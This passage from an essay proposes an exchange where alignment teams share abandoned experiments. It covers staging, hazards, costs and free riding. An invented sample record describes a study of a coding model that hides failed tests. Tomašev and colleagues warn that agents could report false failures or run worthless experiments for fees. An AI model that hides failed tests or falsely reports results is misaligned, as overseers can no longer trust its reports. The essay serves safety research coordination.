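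Paying for failures would also encourage people to produce them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could run worthless experiments to collect fees, or report false failures to mislead rivals. They suggest that sellers put down a deposit and lose it if an audit finds fraud, but admit that this favors organizations with more money.

### An illustrative exchange

Alignment organizations could begin with something simpler than a market. The following design is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

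A neutral nonprofit with its own technical staff would host the exchange, much as Lhasa Limited held toxicology data for competing drug companies. The Frontier Model Forum already has information-sharing agreements with the largest companies, but university groups and small nonprofits would also need to be able to join. The exchange would start with methods that teams had tested on public models and then abandoned, because these reveal the least and are the easiest to check.

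When a team stopped a project, it would fill in a one-page record. The one below is invented.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Rewarding a coding model for admitting mistakes in a separate report makes it hide fewer failed tests |
| Model | A public model with 32 billion parameters, released in early 2026 |
| Who did the work | Two researchers; an AI agent wrote some of the code |
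| Effort spent | About seven weeks |
| Result | Null: the model hid failed tests in 59 of 540 tasks, compared with 65 of 540 without the method |
| Strength of the test | An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 7%; only one training run per version |
| Simplest alternative | A second model that read the coding model's work caught most of the cases |
| Reason for stopping | The alternative was good enough; the team did not conclude that the idea was wrong |
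| Worth another try if | Someone can train several versions, or has a model that hides failures more often |
| Hazards | The prompts that made the model hide failures; the host keeps these |
| Review date | Twelve months after the end of the project |

A rival that heard only that this method had failed might give up on it. A rival with the record could work out that the true effect probably lies between a fall of about five percentage points and a rise of about three. The method is therefore unlikely to halve the problem but might reduce it by a quarter. That range is probably too narrow, because each version had only one training run. A team that needed only a modest improvement could reasonably try again with a larger test.

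The host would check each record for hazards and commercial details, then release it in stages.

| Who can read it | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Members planning a similar experiment | The result, the strength of the test and the reason for stopping | As soon as the host has checked it |
| All members | The full record, with code where possible | After three months |
| Everyone | The full record without hazardous details | After twelve months |
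| Safety staff at affected companies | Hazardous details | When the host and the contributor agree |

To find out about similar failures, a member would send the host a short description of its planned experiment. The host would look for matches without telling other members who had asked, so asking would not reveal a company's plans the way it could with the shared animal studies. The delays are short because a record about a two-year-old model may not be very useful.

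Each record would name its authors and have a permanent reference that others could cite. A company could remain anonymous until the public release. Members would tell the host when a record had changed their plans, and the host would tell the authors. A researcher could then show an employer that a failed project had saved another team two months.

### Likely problems

Researchers might not use the exchange. Many people asked for data from the A4 Alzheimer's trial, but few downloaded its brain scans. A database that people must remember to search would probably also get little use, so members should check for matches routinely when planning a project. Agents could run these checks automatically, and Wang's rule that they must accept or reject each record would make it harder for them to ignore what they find.

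For larger projects, the exchange would not need many readers to be worthwhile. At $150 an hour, the seven weeks that two researchers spent on the sample project would cost $84,000. Writing and checking a record would cost $1,200 if it took a full day. The exchange would therefore cover the cost of its records if one in 70 spared another team a similar project. Nobody knows whether one in 70 would, but the exchange could find out from members' reports of changed plans.

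The exchange could also discourage good ideas too early. *Negative Result Repository*, a blog post about a prototype for automated experiments, describes a session in which 18 of 21 experiments failed, including four attempts to increase the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step of training. The prototype then gave another increase a 0% chance of success. That estimate may well be right, because the proposed value lay between two that had failed. But it also gave 0% to AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, after a single failure. Switching algorithms often requires a new learning rate too, so one failure is weak evidence that AdamW won't work.

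A more sensible estimate starts with no opinion about how often a kind of change works. The chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures and no successes is then 1/(n + 2), which is 33% after one failure and 17% after four. An exchange should therefore report the number and strength of the tests and let readers draw their own conclusions. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that records of failures help agents avoid dead ends but can also stop them from returning to ideas that might work under slightly different conditions. The fields for a review date and for when to try again are meant to prevent this. It would also help if teams wrote down their plans before seeing any records, so that they didn't all start from the same list of discouraged ideas.

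Some members would read other teams' failures and contribute none of their own. Free riding was probably one reason that Arch2POCM, the plan for open drug trials, failed, but its members would have had to pay for expensive new trials. Alignment organizations would be sharing failures they already have, which takes a day of work for each one and perhaps gives up some competitive advantage. A contributor may also benefit when a free rider learns that a safeguard doesn't work. Still, companies would resent a competitor that never contributed. The exchange could show early alerts only to organizations that had contributed recently, while everyone else waited for the public release.

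That rule would tempt members to submit trivial failures and keep the important ones. If the exchange's lawyers approved, the host could ask each member for a confidential list of the projects it had started, then request a short report on a few chosen at random. The host could also rerun some of the cheaper experiments to catch careless or false reports. Companies might refuse to share this list, since it would show an outsider everything they were working on. Without it, the host could not tell how many failures were missing.
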